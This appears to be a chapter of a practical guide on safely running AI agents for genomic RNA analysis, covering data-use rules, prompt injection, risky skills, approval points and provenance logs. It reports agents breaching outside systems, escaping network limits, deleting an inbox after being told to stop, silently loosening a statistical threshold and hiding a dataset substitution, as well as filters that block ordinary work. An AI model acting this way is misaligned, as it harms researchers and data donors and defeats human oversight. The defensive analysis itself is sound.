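*Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, March 2025) states that sharing controlled-access data with public generative AI tools, through prompts or other interfaces, breaks the data use agreement. The underlying rule forbids sharing the data, or anything derived from them, with anyone not named in the access request unless NIH approves in writing. An institution's own privacy contract with an AI company therefore probably isn't enough, and a researcher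 who wants to rely on one should ask NIH first.

An agent can break this rule without anyone pasting data into a prompt. With a hosted model, the result of every tool call goes to the provider. For example, a script might fail on one row of a table:

```
ILLUSTRATIVE ERROR MESSAGE (invented)

merge_tables.R: cannot convert "unknown" to a number
   file    /controlled/phenotypes.csv, row 212
   row     donor_0212, F, born 1961-03-14, BRCA1 carrier, "unknown"
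```

The script was only reporting a formatting problem, but the provider now has a donor's date of birth and genetic status. The trajectory contains the same row, which could reach other people if the laboratory sends the log to a software vendor or publishes it with the paper. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* warns of a similar leak, in which scripts run on participant data carry some of it into public code repositories.

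Models and memory files can leak data as well. NIH treats a generative model developed on controlled-access data as derived data, so the researcher may share it only with approved collaborators and must delete it when the project ends. If an agent stores conclusions and files from one run for use in later ones, as Bioinfoysis does, a laboratory would be wise to delete those too.

NIH describes these rules as interim and has been revising its policies since. In May 2025 it asked for advice on preventing leaks from AI tools (*Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*). In a December *Federal Register* notice (NIH, 2025), it proposed a single policy for all controlled-access data. Its security standards for repositories (NIH, 2025) also cite US rules that keep sensitive personal data away from "countries of concern", which include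 China. Sending such data to a service hosted in China would therefore raise a further problem under those rules, but running a Chinese open-weight model in house would not send the data anywhere.

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* forbids researchers to feed participant-level data into a publicly available generative model, "directly or indirectly", and makes them responsible for compliance. Researchers normally have to analyze the data on UK Biobank's cloud platform, and the *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* says they cannot download individual-level data from it.

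That platform closed abruptly in April 2026 after participants' data appeared for sale online. A UK Biobank (2026) report to its oversight committee describes three cases in which people, not agents, exported de-identified records, in one case through a registered researcher's account. An agent that runs under a researcher's account can usually do whatever that researcher can, which is a good reason to give it a narrower credential.

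*UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a notice from UK Biobank's chief executive, describes a plan to reopen the platform in phases from September. Researchers would not be able to download results at first, and limited manual checks of outputs would begin later in the year. Researchers were still waiting in mid-September. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that the reopening depends on approval from the government's health data controllers, and that new controls will include a 15-minute inactivity timeout. This timeout could interrupt an agent that waits hours for an alignment, depending on how the platform measures activity.

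The UK is moving toward this kind of closed platform more generally. The government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets expectations for publicly funded holders of such data. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), these include secure data environments and controls on international access. The location of a model's servers may therefore matter.

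Running the model locally is not always allowed. UK LLC, which provides a secure environment for linked health studies, currently bars researchers from bringing in any pre-trained model. Where a repository does allow one, it is safest to run both the model and the harness inside the approved environment. Otherwise, a hosted agent can develop the code on invented data with the same column names, and an approved analyst can run it on the real data and send the agent only a description of any error.

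### Text that the agent treats as instructions

A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or tool description that the agent obeys as if the user had written it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns that such text in a dataset's documentation could make an agent silently exclude inconvenient rows.

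Some web pages already include instructions for AI agents, openly and for harmless reasons. UK Biobank's *Data access guide* ends with instructions, apparently added by its publishing platform, for sending the site a question in plain language. An agent that followed them could include details of a confidential project in its question. The network list should therefore cover documentation sites too.

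*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested text-injection attacks on systems in which several language-model agents answer medical questions together. With a medical model and no defense, the attacks succeeded in 54 percent of cases in one system and 45 percent in another. In a separate test on a standard set of medical questions, the paper's defense cut the success rate to between 4 and 7 percent, compared with 10 to 24 percent for the best rival defense. The paper's defense removes only the suspicious sentences, so the system can still answer, and accuracy on questions without injected text changed by less than one point.

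The rival method, PromptArmor, looks for injected commands. It flagged none of the texts in two other sets of tests, because they persuade the model instead of giving it commands. This is a serious gap for data analysis, where a false note that certain samples are unusable could change the result without containing any command. The plan for the RNA run offers some protection because the agent must ask before it removes a sample.

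Filters can also interfere with ordinary work. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on general-purpose agents, tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every attack from a fixed set, but the agent's success rate on tasks with no attack fell from 90 to 54 percent. When the benchmark generated new attacks, 8 percent succeeded despite the filter, a higher rate than the fixed set had achieved with no filter.

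*AutoDojo* also found that vague requests were riskier. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, attacks succeeded on 67 percent of the banking tasks that left the choice of action to the agent and on 14 percent of the fully specified ones. The rates could differ for bioinformatic runs, which aren't the same as medical questions or banking tasks, but these results are another reason to write a detailed plan.

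Since no filter catches everything, a laboratory should also limit what a hijacked agent could do. One way is to keep the agent that reads outside text away from the data. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* describes a partial version, in which one agent searches the literature and databases while another runs code on the data in an isolated environment. The agents still exchange findings, so an injected claim could get through. The agent with the data should therefore also have no way to send files out.

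### Skills and tool servers from other people

Skills and tool servers (programs that offer tools to an agent over a standard connection) bring in both text and code from outside. The agent reads the description and may then run the code with its own permissions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that some marketplaces collect skills from public repositories without a mandatory security review. It also quotes Anthropic's advice to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit the rest thoroughly.

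Malicious or risky skills are common in open registries, though estimates vary with what each study counts. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's figure of over 800 malicious skills planted in the ClawHub registry, about 20 percent of its total. *SkillProbe* (2026) scanned ClawHub's 2,500 most-downloaded skills and rated 10 percent fully clean, 60 percent acceptable with minor findings and 30 percent potentially risky. The proportions were similar at every level of popularity, so a high download count does not indicate that a skill is safe.

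A scanner's warning doesn't prove that a skill is harmful. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found its highest rate of vulnerabilities, 67 percent, among security tools, which often have legitimate reasons to contain suspicious code. A more useful test is whether the skill does anything not listed in its description. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) cites an audit of 49,943 skills that found widespread file access and network requests missing from the skills' descriptions.

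*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) recommends comparing a skill's stated purpose with its code, installation scripts and dependencies, then working out the worst it could do once installed. A skill that plots gene expression has no obvious need to read saved passwords or contact an unfamiliar server. The laboratory should then keep a copy of the exact version it reviewed, because an automatic update could replace it with code that nobody has read. The laboratory can't freeze the code on a tool server that someone else runs, so it should send that server only data it would be willing to disclose.

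### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

Even AI companies have failed to contain their own agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

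Other cases took longer to become public. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April, so the earliest became public after about three months. In September, an OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run. OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported.

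Several of these agents were doing security exercises, so the incidents don't indicate how often an agent analyzing RNA would attack anything. They are more relevant because the people in charge trusted boundaries that did not hold. A laboratory can test its boundaries before a run by trying, from inside the container, to change a dummy file in the raw-data folder, open another project and contact an address that isn't on the list. All three attempts should fail, and the harness should record them so that the same attempt during a real run can raise an alarm.

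### Screening for hazardous biological work

A user can split hazardous biological work into requests that each look routine, and an agent can make this harder to notice because it divides tasks into steps itself. Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026), in *BioVeil MATRIX*, found that two biological agents helped with misuse-relevant requests that standalone models mostly refused. Screening therefore has to consider the original request, the sequence of tool calls and the final output together, along with related runs by the same user. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a classifier that had detected 97.8 percent of hazardous requests by the third message when they were spread over several messages, but 92.0 percent when they were presented as legitimate research. Real pathogen research can resemble hazardous requests, so a flagged run should go to the institution's biosafety officer,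 who can ask about its purpose. Providers of hosted models often do some screening, but a laboratory that runs an open-weight model has to arrange its own.

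## Choosing where a person must approve

Permissions can stop an agent from deleting the raw reads, but they can't settle whether a sample deserves to be excluded. A person has to make that decision, and the simplest way to involve one is to have the agent ask before every action. On a long run, this takes almost as long as the run itself. The average BixBench3 run took 695 turns over 6.8 hours. At 30 seconds a turn, reviewing them all would take

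695 × 30 seconds = 5.8 hours

and would cost about $580 at $100 an hour, compared with $43 for the run. If the agent waited for each answer, the analysis would take more than 12 hours. Thirty seconds may also be too little time. When Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave people a full log of an agent's earlier actions, the median decision took 39 seconds. At that pace, the review would take 7.5 hours.

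### How people respond to approval requests

Most people who are repeatedly asked for approval grant nearly every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. Most of the approved commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

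In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 13.6 percent rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

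The decline suggests that people stop reading prompts as they get used to them, but this can't explain why more than 80 percent of testers missed the command even early on. They had no project of their own at risk, and shell commands can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a Python script doesn't show what the script contains. Likewise, a request to run an R script would look routine even if the script dropped four samples.

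In 80 of the 290 reports, including a few of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 to 9 percent of turns, so experienced users may be watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. This works best when errors are visible, as they often are in software. If treatment labels were swapped in a bioinformatic analysis, the analyst would see nothing wrong and have no reason to interrupt.

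Even attentive people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output over other evidence and to overlook problems the system does not flag. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding defects varied considerably.

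A clearer display doesn't necessarily help people catch an agent's errors. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions, and that summaries could hide errors. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

### Decision rights for the RNA analysis

The analysis plan already lists a few changes that the agent must ask about. Ang and colleagues propose a fuller profile that covers seven kinds of decision. For each kind, the agent has no authority, can only recommend, can act after approval, or can act alone within a stated policy. The table applies the profile to the RNA example and adds a column for actions that the agent may take but must report.

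| Domain | May do | May do, but must report | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Read the twelve samples and the sample sheet | Flag a sample as unusual | Exclude or relabel a sample, or add public samples |
| Methods | Run the planned programs | Install the planned version from another source | Replace DESeq2 or the reference genome |
| Parameters | Apply the planned settings | Use a default where the plan gives no value | Change the read-count filter or the 5 percent threshold |
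| Statistics | Fit the planned model and the listed alternatives | Run extra diagnostics, labeled exploratory | Drop batch from the model or change the comparison |
| Execution | Retry a failed command or request more memory | Rebuild the index from the same genome | Exceed the budget or contact an unlisted address |
| Interpretation | Run the planned pathway comparison | Suggest explanations, labeled as hypotheses | State that the treatment triggers inflammation |
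| Reporting | Draft tables and figures | Draft a summary that lists failed attempts | Omit a planned result or send files outside the laboratory |

In the middle column, the agent has room to explore. Ang and colleagues consider it safe for an agent to try alternative settings if it works on a copy of the data, keeps every result and labels them all exploratory. The same exploration becomes risky if the agent discards the alternatives and uses the chosen setting to support a clinical claim.

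In the published systems reviewed, authority to run code was described more consistently than authority over data selection, parameters and statistics. A laboratory that buys an agent may therefore have to work out for itself which decisions the agent makes alone. The profile is still a proposal, and nobody has tested whether using one reduces errors.

### A rule for placing approval points

Three properties determine whether an action needs a person's approval: how hard it is to reverse, how much depends on it, and whether an automatic check could catch a mistake. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar approach that uses reversibility and potential damage. Fixed rules block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. Automatic checks can replace some of these requests for approval.

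An action that the laboratory can't undo always needs a person's approval. A reversible action needs approval if much of the later analysis depends on it and no automatic check could show whether it was right. The agent can take other actions alone, and the harness involves a person only if a check fails.

| Action | Can the laboratory undo it? | What depends on it | Could a check catch a mistake? | Who decides |
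|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding a sample | Yes, if the files remain | The statistical test and everything after it | It can notice the missing sample but not judge whether it was faulty | A person |
| Changing a threshold | Yes, with a short rerun | The gene list and the pathways | It can notice the change but not judge the reason | A person |
| Installing a package | Yes, inside a container | Every step that uses the package | Usually, by comparing versions and rerunning a finished step | The agent, unless a check fails |
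| Submitting data to a public archive | Often not, once others have copies | Donors' privacy and other people's research | It can test the format but not the donors' consent | A person, every time |

Changing a threshold should need a person's approval, even though rerunning the test takes only minutes. The agent has usually seen the results by then, and it could loosen the threshold until some genes pass. It can still show how the gene list changes at 10 percent by reporting that as an extra analysis and leaving the main result alone.

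The laboratory may also want routine reviews between these decisions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled how often a person should check an agent's work. They had watched eight people supervise agents and found that people who spotted an error commonly traced it to its source, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. Checking more often therefore takes more review time but leaves less work to repeat.

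A simple formula, which is cruder than their model, captures this trade-off:

steps between checks ≈ √(2 × review time / (error rate per step × time per step))

If a review takes 10 minutes, each step takes 20 minutes and 5 percent of steps go wrong, the best interval between reviews is √20, or about 4.5 steps. Over a 20-step analysis, checking after every step would take about 220 minutes in reviews and repeated work. Checking every five steps would take about 96 minutes, and checking only at the end would take about 166. These figures assume that the reviewer catches every error and that the repeated work contains no new ones.

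Zhou and colleagues then tested intermediate checks with 48 people. The checks reduced the time to complete a task by 13.5 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Choosing a sensible place to stop matters more than the exact spacing. In the RNA run, a good place is after the agent has produced the count matrix and the similarity plot but before it tests any genes. The reviewer can then judge the samples without knowing how many genes will pass.

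### What an approval request should show

A person can approve a harmful action because the approval request leaves out the earlier steps that make it harmful. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

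One study tested four versions of an approval screen on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
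| Those details, the original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to its evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Neither screen worked well when a violation depended on several intermediate steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests on each screen. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, so the rates may differ for scientific decisions.

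For the RNA analysis, a useful request would show the change, the reason for it, the alternatives and the effect on the results so far. The agent in the earlier example wanted to remove four samples after the planned test found no significant genes. Its request could look like this:

```
APPROVAL REQUEST (illustrative)

Plan           Use all 12 samples
Change         Exclude samples 05, 06, 07 and 08
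Leaves         4 treated, all in batch 1
               4 untreated, all in batch 2
Effect         No model could separate treatment from batch;
               the completed test would have to run again
Evidence       Sample sheet; similarity plot
Alternatives   Keep all 12 and report the planned result;
               repeat the test leaving out one sample at a time
Agent's reason The four samples sit with the opposite group
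Result so far  Shown after the reviewer's first answer
Answer         Approve / edit / reject
```

The harness should fill in as much of the approval request as it can, copying the first line from the plan and calculating the remaining groups from the sample sheet. The agent supplies the reason, but the person approving should see the facts first because a persuasive explanation could mislead them. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from its automatic reviewer, a model that screens Claude Code's actions, because it was concerned that the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In testing, the reviewer performed worse when it received those messages and the tool results.

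Similarly, the result so far appears last because a researcher who knows that the planned test found nothing may be more willing to accept a doubtful exclusion. The harness can record the researcher's answer before showing the result, then let them confirm or change it.

The option to edit a request is useful when the request is partly right. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that let a person change an action's settings before approving it. The approval should then apply only to that exact action. If the agent edits the script afterwards, the harness should ask for approval again.

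### More approvals or fewer

The case for more approval points is that people should make the consequential decisions and remain responsible for them. The best experimental support comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action blocked 60 percent of those seven. People who set standing rules in advance blocked 40 percent, but received 11 prompts on average instead of 18.

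Most of the difference came from what people approved when asked. Each standing rule could allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask, and people chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under standing rules. A laboratory should therefore settle as many decisions as it can beforehand instead of marking everything "ask". For example, it should decide before a run whether the agent may overwrite the raw reads.

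Eighteen actions are also too few to show what happens after hundreds. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts, and an average BixBench3 run would reach that point in about half an hour if every turn needed approval. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they review, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't prove that people catch more errors in plans.

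The evidence favors a few well-informed approvals during a long run, but it is indirect, because no study here compares different numbers of approval points in a bioinformatic analysis. Yan varied who made the decisions and when, and Hossain and colleagues varied the information. The need for a responsible person doesn't settle how many approvals to require either, because someone can approve 695 commands in a row without judging any of them.

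An automatic reviewer can handle many of the requests that a person no longer sees. In Anthropic's test, its reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, but Anthropic built the reviewer and has an interest in its success. The reviewer did worse in a separate test, missing 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. Anthropic says the reviewer does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

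The reviewer's rules target actions such as deleting data or sending it elsewhere, not errors in the analysis. As first described, it let the agent edit files in the project folder without review, so an agent could remove the batch term from its script without triggering the reviewer. Since August 14, 2026, this reviewer has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. A laboratory on one of these plans has to set up its scientific approval points separately.

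Ang and colleagues suggest measuring whether approval points work, including how long each one takes, how often reviewers override the agent and which errors reviewers find. A laboratory could also occasionally insert a bad request, such as a proposal to drop a good sample, to see whether the reviewer rejects it. If reviewers keep approving these requests, the laboratory should improve the approval form or ask for approval less often.

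### Whether agents ask when they should

With fewer planned approvals, oversight depends more on the agent's own judgment about when to stop. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which is some evidence that its judgment responds to difficulty. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 11 percent of stops were to get approval before acting. Claude itself classified these stops, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

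Individual cases are less reassuring. An Anthropic employee working on a shared cluster asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic notes that the job could have belonged to someone else. Fa and colleagues' agent also tried to work around corrupted files instead of stopping to ask.

Telling the agent to ask for approval isn't enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. The harness therefore has to enforce the approval points, which is difficult if the agent can hide a scientific change inside an ordinary script.

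One solution is to give the agent a single tool for the statistical test instead of general shell access. The tool would read the original count matrix and take the sample list, model formula and threshold as separate inputs. The harness could then compare each input with the plan and pause the run if any differed. In the run that ended with 1,412 genes, this would have stopped the agent at turn 17.

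## Recording the run so that others can reconstruct it

A harness that compares each tool call with the plan can also save the comparison. Someone may need it months later, when a reviewer asks why the gene list is longer than the planned analysis would give, or when a result fails in the laboratory. By then the agent's context is gone, and the analyst may remember only that the run finished. Reconstructing the run requires its provenance, the record of the data, code, settings and decisions that produced the result.

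### What to record

| Record | Question it answers | In the RNA analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and every version of the plan | What did the laboratory ask for? | All twelve samples, 5 percent threshold |
| Model and harness versions, with settings | Which agent did the work? | The exact model version, system prompt and skills |
| Every tool call with its full output | What did the agent do, and what did it see? | The alignment command and STAR's warnings |
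| Database queries, with release and hit count | Did it get the right data, and all of them? | Ensembl release 115; 20 of 340 matching samples |
| Code as the agent ran it | Which calculation produced this number? | Every version of the test script |
| Software environment | Could someone else run it? | A container image with R, DESeq2 and STAR |
| Random seeds | Would a rerun give the same numbers? | The seed for a pathway test that shuffles genes |
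| File checksums | Is this the same file? | The count matrix before and after the test |
| Failed and abandoned attempts | How many analyses did the agent try? | The test on twelve samples before the one on eight |
| Changes of plan, approvals and human edits | Who decided, and when? | The analyst's answer to a request to drop a sample |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of actions, so a record has to preserve the order of tool calls, approvals and side effects. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) includes human edits in its minimum record, so that a reader can tell what the AI system wrote from what the authors finally decided.

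The harness should save the full output because an agent's summary will omit any warning that the agent overlooked. It should also calculate checksums on uncompressed files, because a compressed file can include the time it was created, which changes the checksum even if the data are identical.

### One change of threshold

Suppose the planned test finds nine genes and the agent repeats it with a looser threshold. This harness records changes to the plan but doesn't pause the run for them. A complete log entry could look like this:

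```
LOG ENTRY (invented; checksums shortened)

Written by the harness
Entry          0147 of run rna-03; previous entry 0146 (7c1e...)
Time           2026-10-12 14:32:07 UTC
Model          example-model, version 2026-09-01, default settings
Harness        example-harness 4.2.0
Plan           version 1 (b82f...)
Tool call      run_test(samples = all 12,
                        model = batch + treatment,
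                        threshold = 0.10)
Changed        threshold, from 0.05 in entry 0146
Plan value     0.05; a change needs approval
Approval       none requested
Inputs         counts.tsv (3fa9...), samples.csv (91d0...)
Code           test.R (e07b...), same as in entry 0146
Environment    container image 5d2c...; R 4.5.1, DESeq2 1.48.1
Random seed    none used
Exit status    finished without error
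Full output    logs/0147.txt (a6f3...)
Output file    genes_10.csv (c4d2...)
Result         31 genes pass; entry 0146 gave 9

Written by the agent
Reason         "Few genes pass. 10 percent is common in exploratory work."
```

The agent chose the 10 percent threshold after seeing the shorter list of nine genes, and it didn't ask for approval. The threshold is not wrong in itself, but it means accepting about three false discoveries among 31 genes, compared with fewer than one among the nine.

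If the laboratory had kept only the final script, a reader would see twelve samples, the planned model and a threshold of 0.10. Comparing the script with the plan would also show that the threshold had changed. But the reader couldn't tell whether the agent changed it before or after seeing a result, whether it tried other thresholds, or whether anyone agreed to the change. Running the script again would produce the same 31 genes without revealing any of this history.

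Cutting the longer list at 5 percent might not recover the original nine genes, because DESeq2's low-count filter depends on the threshold and can change the adjusted p-values.

### Replaying, reconstructing and justifying

Replaying a computation means running the same code on the same files with the same software and getting the same output. This often fails even for work done by people. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose listed software still installed. Only 1,203 ran to the end without an error, and 879, or 8 percent, reproduced the original result. The most common cause of failure was missing or unsuitable software libraries.

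Agents don't reliably save this information unless the harness makes them. Brueckner and colleagues gave 20 research prompts to their own open-source assistant, K-Dense BYOK, and to two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Science and Biomni Lab. K-Dense BYOK delivered a record of the software environment every time, and the other two never did. Claude Science used the same model as K-Dense BYOK, so the model doesn't explain the difference between those two. However, the developers ran and scored the comparison themselves, and they counted only delivered files, which excluded the code and environment records that Claude Science keeps inside the application.

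Reconstructing the decisions means finding out what the agent chose, what information it had at the time and which options it rejected. Running the agent again is unreliable because it may choose differently, and the model may no longer be available. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had to replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one of the systems they tested because Anthropic had retired it. The laboratory therefore has to record each decision as the agent makes it.

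Replaying or reconstructing a run doesn't show that a claim based on it is justified. Ang and colleagues give the example of a family tree of bacterial genomes, which anyone can reproduce but which doesn't prove that one patient infected another. In the RNA analysis, a perfect record of how the agent found nine genes wouldn't show that the treatment triggers inflammation, because a shift in the mix of cell types could produce the same list.

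A record can make a claim easier to judge. Ang and colleagues propose a claim-to-evidence graph, which links each statement in the conclusion to the statistical result behind it, and that result to the decisions, software, reference data and samples that produced it. The graph keeps statements separate when they need different evidence. For example, "expression of these genes rises under treatment" might count as statistically supported, while "the treatment triggers inflammation" remains only plausible.

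### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

The agent's reason in entry 0147 is plausible, but it may not be why the agent loosened the threshold. A language model writes explanations as it writes everything else, by continuing the text in its context, and nothing ensures that they match what led to a choice. Brueckner and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. The agent may have loosened the threshold because the list looked short, then mentioned exploratory work because that is how people usually justify such a change.

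A better way to find the cause of a choice is to change the suspected cause and see whether the choice changes. Luo and colleagues did this with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning studies on their own. Each system had to pick the best of five research attempts. At first, one attempt had the best training, validation and test results, and the systems picked it 78.5 and 82.0 percent of the time, respectively. When the researchers reversed only the order of the test results, the systems picked that attempt 43.5 and 31.5 percent of the time. The test results had clearly influenced the choice, although they should play no part in it.

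A laboratory could test entry 0147 in the same way. It would restore the agent's context from just before the decision, then run the step several times with the original nine genes and several times with 900. If the agent loosens the threshold mainly when the list is short, the length of the list probably drove the choice. This works only if the log contains the full context and the model is still available.

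For routine oversight, a short decision record is enough. Ang and colleagues suggest listing the decision, the alternatives, the evidence or rule applied, the uncertainty, the person who approved it and the files it affects. A reader can check most of these against other records. The record doesn't need to include the agent's private reasoning, and the laboratory should label any reason the agent gives as the agent's own statement.

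### Why the harness must write the log

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that recording tools exist but that systems rely on the agent to produce and check the record, which agents rarely do without prompting. An agent that misread a sample sheet would also describe the sheet incorrectly in its log. The harness can record the actual tool calls and results whether or not the agent understood them.

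K-Dense BYOK keeps two separate records of a run. The agent writes a notebook of hypotheses, methods and conclusions, while the application adds a line to a separate log for each tool call the agent makes. When the agent runs a script, the application compares the project folder before and after to see which files changed. It labels the link between the script and a file "observed" if the comparison is clear, "inferred" if another step might have made the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the agent's own report.

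The application can then flag outdated conclusions. If the agent describes a plot in its notebook and later regenerates the plot after fixing a bug, the checksum changes, and the application marks the notebook's reference to the plot as stale.

This recorder doesn't calculate checksums for files larger than 512 MB, and many files of raw sequencing reads are larger than that. It also doesn't yet capture the software environment. The log is a plain text file in the project folder. The agent has no dedicated tool for writing to it but could change it with shell commands, so the operating system should be configured to prevent this.

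Many logs protect old entries with a hash chain, in which each entry contains the checksum of the one before. If someone edits entry 0146, its checksum no longer matches the one stored in entry 0147. A person who controls the whole file could recalculate every later checksum, so someone outside the project should keep a copy of a recent checksum.

A hash chain can't reveal an action that the harness never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore separates integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (every relevant action has an entry). Checking completeness requires a record from another system. On a shared computing cluster, for example, the job scheduler keeps its own list of jobs, and a job that appears there but not in the harness's log shows that the log is incomplete.

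The distinction affects what a laboratory can claim. Suppose it states that a person approved every change to the plan in October. Entry 0147 contradicts this if the approval records for the period are complete. To support the statement, the laboratory would need evidence that the log captured every change and that a person approved each one beforehand. If a relevant part of the log is missing and nothing else contradicts the statement, it is undecidable under Zhao's rule.

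Approvals should also be recorded by a system that the agent can't write to. In Zhao's invented example, an agent logs a user's confirmation in a chat window before it sends an email, but the server that issues permissions has no record of it. The confirmation may be genuine, but it doesn't satisfy the policy. For the RNA run, the approval system should record the exact change, such as "threshold from 0.05 to 0.10", with the reviewer's name and the time.

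### How much logs help a reviewer

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help a reviewer find faulty research. They looked for four flaws: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and reporting only the best of several results. For each flaw, they assembled 200 AI-generated projects, half with the flaw, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each one.

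| What the reviewing model received | Correct judgments | Flawed projects detected | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| The paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model did no better than chance. Selective reporting, the flaw most like the change in entry 0147, was especially hard to detect from the paper. The model detected 32 percent of those cases from the paper alone and 67 percent with logs and code.

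The logs also contained explanations for choices that the generated paper left out. In one run, Agent Laboratory replaced the supplied dataset with an artificial one and didn't mention the substitution in its paper, but it noted in the logs that this would allow faster training or prototyping.

The gain in ordinary use could be smaller. The researchers edited the projects to plant flaws that rarely or never occurred naturally. To create data leakage, for example, they changed the code and altered the logs to match, so the evidence was certain to be there. The projects were all in machine learning, and the experiment didn't test logs and code separately.

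False alarms would also be common. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 projects had a flaw, the model would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound projects. Fewer than one in four flagged projects would be faulty, so a person would still have to check each one.

### Formats for sharing the record

A laboratory can keep its log in any format, but a shared format lets other people's software read the log. The most general is PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV describes provenance using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as the count matrix. An activity is a process, such as the statistical test. An agent is the person, organization or software responsible. Named relations connect them. For example, the test *used* the count matrix, the gene list *was generated by* the test, and the test *was associated with* the analyst. A reader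 can follow these relations backwards from a gene list to its raw data.

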